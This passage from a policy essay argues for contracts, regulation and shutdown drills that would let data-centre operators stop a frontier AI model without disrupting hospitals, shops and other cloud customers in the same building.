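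Developers also have reasons to use several suppliers and sites. No single supplier can deliver all the chips they want, and a developer with several suppliers can keep working when one fails. Developers also want to sell models where companies already keep their data, usually in a shared cloud region. OpenAI began offering its models on Amazon Bedrock in 2026, which put them in more of those regions while its own campus in Abilene was growing.

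The companies that decide whether to mix frontier AI with other cloud services also bear only part of the risk. If shutting down a model stopped a shop's checkout in the same region, the shop would lose sales, and the cloud company might owe it only a modest credit. The shop could not have chosen a safer building, because cloud companies do not tell customers which halls contain AI. Companies that separate AI only because it is technically convenient could therefore stop doing so when the technology or the price of chips changes.

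### Rules and contracts that could preserve separation

A contract could protect AI tenants from one another. The landlord could assign each tenant to named halls with their own breakers and backup power, and promise not to put anyone else's work there. The contract could also cancel a tenant's rent whenever a problem with a neighbour's model closed the tenant's halls. At Colossus 2, where Anthropic may be paying far more than it agreed to in May, the rent clause would give SpaceX a strong financial reason to make sure it could stop Grok without closing Anthropic's halls.

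Ordinary cloud customers have less bargaining power, so they would need help from regulators. Under another of Kidron's amendments, the British regulator Ofcom could bring even a small data centre under the new security rules if its failure would seriously disrupt the economy or daily life. Ofcom would have to consider the data centre's customers and its links to essential services. Officials could use the same information to identify the data centres where a shutdown would do the most harm and ask cloud companies to keep frontier models out of them.

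A stricter option is to cap the number of important customers, such as hospitals or payment companies, that can depend on any building that also runs a frontier model. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026) records a similar proposal to limit how many customers in one sector a company could serve if it managed their computer systems. Cloud companies would probably object that they move work between buildings all the time, and that a fixed cap could force them to turn away a hospital with no better option.

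A cheaper option would be to let AI and ordinary work share a site only if the operator can stop them separately. SB 1047's duty to shut down one customer's machines is a useful starting point, but a new law should also cover smaller groups of chips in cloud regions and require operators to keep other customers running where possible. Officials would then need the authority to order such narrow shutdowns. An amendment in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026) would let a British minister direct companies to disable particular hardware or software for national security, which could mean disabling a few racks instead of a whole data centre.

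The drills in the British last-resort proposal could test whether such an order would work. For example, an operator could switch off its AI halls for an hour once a year and report which other services failed. It could repeat the test before a new tenant moved in, since a site's users might change between annual drills.
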